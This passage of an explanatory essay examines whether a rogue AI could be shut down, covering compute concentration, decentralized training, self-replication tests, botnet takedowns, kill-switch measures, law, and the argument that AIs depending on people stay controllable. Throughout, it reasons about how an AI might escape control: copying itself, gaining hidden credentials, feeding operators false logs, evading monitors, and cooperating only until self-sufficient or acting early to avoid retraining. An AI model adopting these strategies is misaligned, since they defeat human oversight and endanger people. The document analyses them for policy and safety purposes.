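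This concentration makes it much easier to shut down an AI that runs in the usual places, because one country's government has authority over most of the hardware and a handful of companies operate it. But even if the five American companies had switched off everything they owned at the end of 2025, the remaining 29% would have been enough for about 300,000 copies of a trillion-weight model.

The AI developers control even less of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's total. They could stop the models on their own servers, but someone who had stolen the weights could in principle use any of the other four fifths of the hardware.

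### Running and training a model over the internet

An AI that could not get hold of a large server might combine many small computers. People have run models this way, but slowly. In 2022 the volunteer project Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on consumer GPUs in different places and generated about one token a second. The delay comes largely from the distance between machines. If ten machines hold the pieces of a model and each message takes 50 milliseconds, the messages alone add half a second to every token, so a plan of 10,000 tokens would take at least 83 minutes. Faster or fewer links would reduce the delay, but the model would still stop if a piece became unavailable and there was no spare copy.

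Training over the internet is harder because the machines have to exchange far more data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) would take 5,000 years to train with the simplest method and typical home upload speeds. Several companies have still trained smaller models this way by making the machines communicate less.

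The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts communication about 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. When the company Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-weight model INTELLECT-1, the computers worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. The loss in quality grows with the number of sites. Extrapolating from small tests, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as one data centre to reach the same result.

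At the end of 2025, the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest ordinary ones. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for ordinary training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a network of volunteers would be some years behind the leading companies but could still train a useful model.

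Large companies have a different reason to spread training out. One site may not be able to get enough electricity, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version of the Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres. The newer version needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures.

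A training run that can survive a hardware failure can also survive somebody unplugging one of its sites. In a run that uses the DiLoCo training method, every site has a full copy of the model, and each copy remains after the run ends unless the operators delete it. The company Pluralis uses another method, in which each participant holds only a piece of the model, so nobody has a working model if enough participants leave the network.

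An AI wouldn't need any of this to keep running, because a finished model runs without further training. But anyone trying to prevent the training of a more capable successor would have to monitor more than the largest data centres. Epoch AI similarly points out that regulation is much easier to enforce while the biggest training runs take place at a few large sites.

### Whether AI models can copy themselves

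At present, people usually make the copies of an AI system. Developers start new ones to serve more users, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the fear that a powerful AI might evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. It also cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

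Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) found that models with more general ability succeeded more often. The correlation was 0.69, which means that general ability statistically accounts for about half of the variation between models. One of the more successful models had only 32 billion weights, so a model doesn't have to be among the largest to pass such a test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), newer models generally got further than older ones from the same company. Some of the failures were refusals, which reflect a model's training more than its ability.

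The tests show that the copying rate *r* can now be above zero when researchers set the task and provide a suitable environment. They don't provide an estimate of the removal rate *s*. A new copy may run only until the server's owner looks at the bill, and no test has measured how long that would take.

### What happened when people shut down botnets

Botnets are the nearest thing to real evidence about removing an AI from many machines. Police forces and technology companies have been trying to shut botnets down for almost two decades. They have often taken control from the operators quickly, but have taken much longer to clean the infected computers.

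| Botnet | Main action against it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From early 2009, companies and researchers cut it off from its operators | Nearly a million infected computers six years later |
| GameOver Zeus | In June 2014, police in several countries and private companies took control of it | Infections fell by 31% in about six weeks, but a new version appeared in July |
| TrickBot | In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of 128 known control servers | The operators rebuilt it and kept it going until early 2022 |
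| Emotet | In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers | It returned after about ten months |

The TrickBot botnet case closely resembles the race between copying and removal. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers on their initial list. The operators tried to add 59 new ones, and the companies disabled all but one. This took about a week. Removing 94% of the servers still wasn't enough, because the operators were free to start again.

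The Emotet takedown took much more preparation. German police began investigating the botnet in August 2018, nearly two and a half years before the takedown. In April 2021, the police also used the botnet's own update system to remove the software from infected computers. Emotet still came back that November, with help from TrickBot.

Conficker shows how long software can survive when nobody is trying to keep it running. Its operators abandoned it, and several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that these centres had no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced old computers.

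In one respect, an AI would be harder to stop than a botnet. Police usually disable a botnet by cutting the infected computers off from the people who control them. The software may keep running, but it does very little without orders. A full copy of an AI could make its own decisions, so cutting it off from the other copies would not be enough. People would have to find and stop each machine, which is the slow part of a botnet takedown.

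However, Conficker lasted because it was a small program that most owners never noticed. A trillion-weight model needs a terabyte of memory and an expensive server. Sending 1 terabyte at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second takes about 37 hours, which is easy to notice, although a data centre's connection could send it in minutes. Botnets like Conficker are therefore a better guide to small models on home computers than to the largest models in data centres.

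Police also faced limits that might not apply in an emergency. Nobody would have disconnected a country from the internet or cut off a city's electricity to stop bank fraud, and most takedowns left the infected computers switched on because their owners needed them. Some of the machines therefore survived because nobody thought stopping them was worth the disruption.

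## Ways of shutting AI hardware down and what they cost

In an emergency, people could go much further than police did against botnets. The options range from ending a single program to turning off a building, blacking out a region or trying to disable electronics across a continent. Broader measures reach more copies of an AI but also harm more bystanders. Narrow measures do little harm, but they require knowing exactly where the AI is running.

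Each measure also has an owner, the organisation with the technical means to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the owner may not be the company that developed the AI. The table compares the main measures, excluding global ones. The times are rough estimates and assume that the owner has already agreed to act.

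| Measure | Who can carry it out | Time to take effect | What it leaves | Who else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the program | The developer or whoever runs the AI | Seconds to minutes | Stored weights; copies elsewhere | The AI's users |
| Revoke cloud access | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Copies on other companies' hardware | Other work on the same account |
| Cut a site's network | The site's operator; network companies | Minutes to hours | The AI, running but isolated | Everyone else who uses the site |
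| Cut a site's power, including backup | The site's operator | Minutes, once staff reach the switches | Copies at other sites | Everyone else who uses the site |
| Refuse to renew chip licences | Whoever issues the licences | Up to the length of a licence | Older chips that need no licence | Other users of the licensed chips |
| Withhold spare parts and new chips | Manufacturers; governments | Years | All hardware that still works | Manufacturers and other buyers |
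| Cut a region's power | Power companies; grid operators; governments | Minutes, or days where sites have fuel | Sites with their own power; other regions | Everyone in the region |

### Stopping the program

A developer can stop a program on its own servers almost at once, and users can usually wait or switch to another model. Commercial products already offer finer control over agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. The product can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that an agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the product works even if the agent tries to evade it.

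A cloud company can close the account that an AI's servers run under, even if the AI's developer refuses to act. But it can only close accounts it knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents in tests have already acquired credentials their operators didn't know they had.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which all the narrow measures fail, even though it involves no superintelligence or secret data centre. A developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and creates new credentials for itself. The developer can't shut it down because it has no control over the adapted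 model or the hardware. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because nobody has a full list of them, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the agent has been giving it false logs.

Stopping a model may not stop an agent that uses it. The model works inside a "harness", a small program that gives it instructions, memory and tools. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a 2026 newspaper article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says that a harness cut off from one company's model could connect to another's. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent. That seems too strong, because few companies run the largest models and they could all refuse the same harness once they recognised it. However, they could not stop it from using a model that somebody had downloaded.

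### Turning off a building

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND quoted in the same article, says shutting down a single data centre could be "trivially easy". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar judgment about AI that runs only in data centres, but predicts that shutdown would be much harder once an AI has spread to personal computers.

A data centre operator's staff can turn off both the grid supply and the backup generators, but a power company can only turn off the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and therefore call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. If the operator won't cooperate, they think a court order is the more realistic way to stop the site, but that takes time.

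Turning off a whole building also stops everything else in it, which might include a hospital's records or a bank's payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips and other important computing in separate buildings for this reason. Operators can also unplug only the AI servers, which outsiders could check with cameras or inspections.

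Cutting the network leaves the AI running, but it could stop a copy of the weights from leaving the building while people shut off the power. A data centre's connection could carry a terabyte in minutes, so it might matter whether the network or the power is cut first. Cutting only some of the connections may achieve very little. Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking every path means reaching many private companies, and that missing one path is a problem.

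### Chips that need permission to run

All the measures so far require people to find the AI. A chip that stops working without permission could be shut down even in a building nobody knew about. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips with an "operating license". A secure part of the chip would check for a valid digital licence and stop the chip from running without one. If licences expired regularly, an authority could shut down a chip by not renewing its licence.

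How fast this works depends on how long the licences last. Suppose they last 30 days and expire evenly over the month. If the authority stops renewing them, half the chips will stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. With one-day licences, all the chips will stop within a day, but a fault that kept the authority offline for a day would also stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals.

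Versions of this technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, Axios reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that manufacturers would probably have to build this protection into the chip, and that it may be difficult to design. The chip's owner would have years to look for weaknesses. CNAS also suggests that countries would need to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, since buyers could otherwise get unlicensed chips elsewhere.

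The licensing authority would itself be a target. An attacker who stole its digital signing key could issue valid licences to any chip, making the control useless, and one who took over its renewal system could turn off chips that people needed. A rogue AI with strong hacking abilities might try either, so a system meant to control such an AI could give it a way to disable computers worldwide. Several authorities with separate keys would reduce this risk but make renewals slower. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this reasonable worry to an extreme, claiming that mandatory switches would cause the disaster they are supposed to prevent.

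Licensing new chips also wouldn't cover the chips people already own, so it would limit the AI's growth long before it could remove the AI. If every new AI chip needed a licence from now on, and the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would provide at most about 15% of the total after two years. Based on the earlier estimate for the end of 2025 and growth since then, that 15% would still have room for well over a million copies of a trillion-weight model.

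### Withholding chips and blacking out regions

Refusing to supply spare parts and new chips would take years to shut down an AI's hardware, but the hardware would fall behind everyone else's much faster than it shrank. If a group of sites lost 9% of its accelerators a year while everyone else's computing power grew 2.6-fold, the group's computing power relative to theirs would drop to about 35% of its starting level after one year and 12% after two. Withholding chips is therefore better for keeping an AI behind its rivals than for shutting it down.

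The US Commerce Department has already used export rules to block sales of advanced chips to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter rules. One reason for the push is the allegation that Megaspeed, a data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If that is true, a buyer with enough money and intermediaries can get round the rules, and an AI with human helpers might be able to as well.

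Cutting a region's power affects every site that depends on the grid, including ones nobody has identified. But large data centres have generators and most homes do not, so the AI might keep running through the first hours of a blackout while most homes had no power. People who rely on medical equipment at home would be in danger long before a data centre that had reduced its power use ran out of fuel. A regional blackout would make sense mainly against an AI running on many small computers without backup power, and even then copies in other regions would survive.

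### Which governments could order a shutdown

The United States has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, though not by turning off hardware. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter with immediate effect.

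Export law plausibly covers a model's weights, but Rozenshtein says it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The order concerned who could use the models and, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to turn off any servers. It worked because the company complied, so a similar order would not stop a system that had escaped its developer's control.

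Colgan and colleagues also conclude that under current American law, neither federal nor state officials could quickly cut the power to stop an AI. The rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that the AI might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. In a disaster that threatened the whole country, officials might act first and deal with the courts later. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system on known hardware, where officials would probably hesitate to break the law.

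A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that the company does not offer to others. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

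Other American measures are weaker or unfinished. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports. Two days later, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

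Critics doubt that a legal power to shut AI down would help much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His point about speed is stronger, because the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, but it supports faster reporting more than it supports having no shutdown power.

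The European Union's AI Act requires developers of some systems to design them to be able to halt in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, finds that no authority can order a running system into that state and that no law in force is directed at the companies that run AI's infrastructure. The study treats the AI Act as a partial precedent because the Act gives authorities powers over which products are on the market. Taking a product off the market stops lawful sales but would not stop a stolen copy from running.

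In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would give ministers emergency powers to turn off data centres and AI systems. It would also require operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Eleven MPs supported it, but as of May 2026 the government had not endorsed it (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an article by lawyers, says existing British export law could cover AI but is mainly meant to stop technology leaving the country. Ministers can also make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though nobody has tested whether they could use these to close a data centre.

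China's government probably has the broadest powers. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions during public emergencies. Even before that law existed, the authorities cut off most internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months, starting in 2009. The computers stayed on, but the shutdown shows that a government can isolate a large region if it is willing to accept the harm.

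In late 2026 several governments could make a cooperative company withdraw a model, but explicit powers to shut down hardware quickly are hard to find, and a government could use them only within its own borders. A shutdown in one country can also harm people in another. The June order cut off British users from Anthropic's models without warning. Colgan and colleagues criticize current American proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

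### RAND's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three ways a government might counter an AI that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools used against the rogue AI. Vermeer chose these options because the United States could conceivably use them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

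Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his pessimistic findings don't apply to them. He suggests that authorities would probably do better to use these measures if they could identify specific targets. He also assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers, in which case premise 3 of the dependence argument would already be false.

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can damage the electronics attached to them. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at more than 75% of the maximum field strength. Each would cover about 100,000 square kilometres at that strength, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

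Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right machines. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. He thinks a pulse might well disrupt the power grid, which would harm everyone. People could then lack the electricity and communications they needed to fight an AI that survived on shielded machines or was restored from a backup. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse may not be a viable option.

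An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but Vermeer expects it to be incomplete. He considers three approaches.

- The networks that make up the internet tell each other where to send data. To stop this worldwide, the United States would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably abroad.
- The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the twelve sets of central servers behind it, so this approach looks easier. But other computers keep copies of the records, and it would take about a day before most lookups failed. People need the names far more than an AI would.
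- Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, private links and satellites. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time, although cutting the busiest connections could slow traffic severely.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate. A shutdown would slow both the AI's copying and people's removal of the copies, so it would help only if it slowed the copying more. Hospitals, banks, traffic control and many industrial systems would be disrupted. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody had prepared for the shutdown.

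The third option is to release AI tools that spread by themselves. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would look for copies of the AI and delete them. These tools could target the AI more precisely than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has shown that they would work against a sophisticated opponent. They could also have unintended effects or get out of control themselves. Digital vermin would also compete for computing power with everyone else using the same machines.

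Vermeer finds none of the three methods likely to be reliable, and puts more weight on prevention and on plans that countries agree on before a crisis. He describes his analysis as preliminary, and it relies mostly on reasoning from published facts about weapons and networks. His conclusion would hold even if the estimated number of detonations were wrong by a factor of two, because his main objections concern shielding, retaliation and harm to people.

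### Noticing takes longer than stopping

Every measure in the table starts with somebody noticing a problem. The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives some idea of how long that can take. The dates below come from press reports and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems |
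| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them |
| 21 | OpenAI disclosed its finding |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Anthropic took only hours to carry out the June order, so in these two cases noticing the attack and identifying its source took far longer than stopping a model on known servers. The comparison is loose because Anthropic was withdrawing a commercial service, while OpenAI was dealing with agents in a test. But if an AI could copy itself, and each copy made new ones at an average rate of one a week, one copy would have become between three and four, on average, in those nine days.

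OpenAI has since set up software that watches the written reasoning of its agents and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. The staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the company could have stopped them before they did any harm. But this is OpenAI's own claim about an incident it had already studied, and the next one may look different.

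Anthropic's test results are a reason for caution about monitoring. The company ran ten trials of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. A 30-minute rule doesn't help with an attack that never triggers an alert. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

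### Finding out who is responsible

Defenders have to work out where an attack comes from before they can stop it. RAND examined this problem in "Robot Insurgency", an exercise it ran four times. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. These responses were incompatible, so the group could not prepare for all the possibilities at once.

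Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. The second judgment partly reflects the scenario, since RAND decided in advance how far the AI had spread. The disagreement about responses is more informative because it came from the participants. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan before any crisis.

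After Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, at least four days passed before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably to blame. OpenAI is an American company and could examine its own records. Tracing an AI that ran on stolen or hidden hardware would probably take longer. If the US government blamed China in the meantime, it might retaliate against China and then need China's help to shut down copies on Chinese hardware.

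## Whether needing people makes an AI controllable

Premise 5 of the dependence argument requires people to notice a dangerous AI in time and act against it together, which would be hard for governments that were blaming one another for its attacks. The argument also assumes that if an AI needs people, people can decide what it does. Needing people gives them that control over a patient, who mostly does what nurses ask, but not over a king, who commands the soldiers, cooks and tax collectors he needs.

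### Why an AI that needs people has reason to keep them alive

The best case for the argument starts with AI Impacts' claim that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make new chips. Even if the AI believed it could do this work, its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as capable as a human's would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have capable hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog, estimates that a superintelligence would need the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years and proposes making a deal with it.

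RAND reached a related conclusion. In May 2025 Vermeer described its study of human extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change. They judged that some people would probably survive a nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though either would be immensely difficult. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

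1. It adopts human extinction as an objective.
2. It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It persuades people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can carry on without people to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer says an attempt to kill everyone would fail unless the AI met all four conditions, but that someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The fourth condition is weaker than self-sufficiency. An AI whose only goal was to kill everyone would need to keep running only until the last survivors died, which might happen before its chips wore out. AI Impacts considers an AI that aims to continue existing afterwards, which is much harder to achieve.

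The two arguments show only that killing everyone would defeat an AI's own aims if it has long-term aims, needs people and knows that it needs them. AI Impacts accepts that this would not deter an AI without long-term aims, and that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI could also make a mistake. One reader imagined a system that caused a disaster and learned only later that it needed maintenance from people who were dead. Another replied that an AI capable of killing everyone at once would be unlikely to overlook such an obvious need. This reply works well for a carefully planned attack, but less well for a weaker AI that causes a catastrophe by accident.

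The deterrent also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it cooperates. Suppose it has a 10% chance of keeping its hardware running after killing everyone, and a 50% chance of achieving its aims if it cooperates. Cooperating is the better option. But if it learns that people are about to shut it down for good, its chance of succeeding by cooperating falls to almost zero, and the 10% gamble becomes better. Threatening to shut an AI down could therefore weaken its reason for keeping people alive.

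Neither argument shows that people could make the AI do what they want. Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, but she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

### Needing workers without obeying them

An AI that needs some workers could pay, persuade or threaten them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that people's ability to unplug servers would make it harder for AIs to overpower humanity, but he takes little comfort from it. He argues that the AIs could find human allies to own property and servers on their behalf, and that the authorities might see nothing unusual.

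Karnofsky also estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run. If it is even roughly right, the AIs could earn a lot of money and would have plenty to offer in return for help.

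AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to win over all the people with the relevant skills, who live all over the world and may have very different beliefs. This is harder than persuading a few people of its choice. The strength of the reply depends on how rare the skills are. If *N* people can do a job and the AI needs *k* of them, refusing to work stops the AI only if the share who refuse is greater than

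1 − k / N

If an AI needed 5,000 electricians and a million could do the work, more than 99.5% of them would have to refuse to prevent it from being done. If the AI needed 5,000 engineers to service a particular machine and only 6,000 could do it, 17% refusing would be enough.

Specialists such as chip engineers would therefore have far more power over an AI than the general public would. But their refusal would take years to have an effect. Workers in the power industry could stop the AI much sooner, but there are more of them and their skills are more common. The AI could also hire people through an ordinary company, and they might not know they were working for an AI.

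Critics of the RAND study object that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered. They argue that an AI that gained control this way could take its time with whatever it wanted to do next, including making itself independent of people. The example leaves out the German army, which was already deep inside the country and stayed to occupy it. An AI would also need people or machines to enforce its orders.

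Human enforcers can refuse orders too. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. So a ruler's dependence on the ruled gives the ruled real power, though often not enough. The figures also leave out populations that never managed to organise a large campaign. Nonviolent campaigns are more likely to succeed when soldiers and police change sides. An AI that needed people to maintain its chips but used robots as police would not face that risk.

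### Waiting until it no longer needs people

An AI could also cooperate until machines could do all the work. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance of winning together. He expects some warning signs, but says people can start fighting very quickly.

AI Impacts answers that an AI would have to test its skills before relying on them. It might be able to hide its real aims, but it would find it much harder to hide a chip factory or a power grid. This is a strong reply if the AI has to practise in secret. But if companies automate the chip industry as quickly as Cotra expects, the AI could probably learn everything it needed openly.

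Cotra also expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. If so, people might not notice when withholding their labour stopped being a threat. She still finds the idea of dependence useful in practice, because an AI trying to take over soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

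Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers keep replacing and retraining their models. If a developer has a 30% chance each year of retiring or changing an AI, the AI's chance of lasting ten years unchanged is 0.7^10, or about 3%. An AI with aims its developer would not approve of might therefore act early, while it still needed people and was easier for them to stop. But if it expected its successors to share its aims, it would lose little by waiting.

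### Whether dependence favours helpful AI

Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people well because the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with a mathematical model of natural selection. In the model, some kinds of AI become more common because they produce more copies, and none of them plan or bargain.

Copies of an AI belong to families that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, a copy either provides a service to people, which uses a share *c* of its resources, or uses all its resources to make more copies. With probability *p*, a failure hits the whole family at once. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. A family may also be able to restore some of its own copies, with capacity *a* relative to people's.

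Helping people works like insurance in this model. It slows a family's growth in normal times but brings more help after a failure. If people provide no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a family the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/(2s−1) − (1−p)a/(2s−1)

or zero if the result is negative (and at most one). The formula applies when people choose better than chance, so *s* is above one half. The table uses values from one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping.

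| How often people restore a helpful copy (*s*) | AI cannot restore itself (*a* = 0) | AI has a tenth of people's capacity | AI has a fifth of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |

Even when an AI depends completely on people, and people can perfectly tell helpful copies from selfish ones, it behaves helpfully only 20% of the time. If people cannot tell them apart, dependence produces no helpful behaviour, because every family of copies gets the same help whatever it does. The benefit of dependence also disappears once the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, long before it is self-sufficient.

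Lo and Zhao describe two ways the dependence could weaken. A family might invest in restoring itself, and selection would favour this over helping people once it gave more protection for the same resources. Or the number of copies might grow until people could restore only a small fraction of them.

The model does support AI Impacts' view on extinction. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so failures reduce the number of AIs and the harm they do. Under the model's assumptions, the human population may decline for long periods but never dies out. That protection is gone once AIs can restore themselves well enough to grow in number without people. In one such case, people came out ahead within ten human generations in only 52% of 1,000 simulations that started from the same conditions.

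These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real AI systems. The model also leaves out an AI that understands its situation and behaves well only while it needs help. The model's most useful result is probably that people have to direct their help towards the AIs that treat them well, because being needed is not enough by itself.

### Why people might not act together

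Directing help in this way takes effort, but everyone benefits, including people who made no effort. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, the people who make the effort do worse than those who don't, and the practice dies out. It can survive if the people who make the effort gain enough extra benefit and there are enough of them at the start.

Governments would face a similar problem with a shutdown that works only if every country takes part. Suppose ten countries each have copies of a dangerous AI. Each country loses 5 units by shutting down its own copies and gains 20 if all ten succeed. A country should therefore join only if it sees more than a 25% chance that the other nine will all join. If it gives each of them an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all nine do is 39%, so it should join. At 80% each, the chance is only 13%, so it should stay out.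 All ten countries could want the shutdown and still fail because they had modest doubts about one another.

Governments can make huge sacrifices quickly when they see a clear danger. In the spring of 2020, they told about half the world's population to stay at home, mostly within a few weeks, which is some evidence for premise 5. But each country could slow the spread of Covid-19 at home even if its neighbours did nothing, whereas one country's shutdown would achieve much less against an AI with copies in the other nine. A closer comparison would be an agreement that fails if a single country breaks it, and such agreements are much harder to reach.

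### When people need the AI too

People may also come to depend on the AI. Karnofsky expects them to use AI systems throughout the economy because doing so will be profitable. As more banks, delivery companies and power grids rely on the same AI, switching it off will disrupt more services. He suggests that AIs with enough weapons and human allies could also deter an attack, much as some small countries do today.

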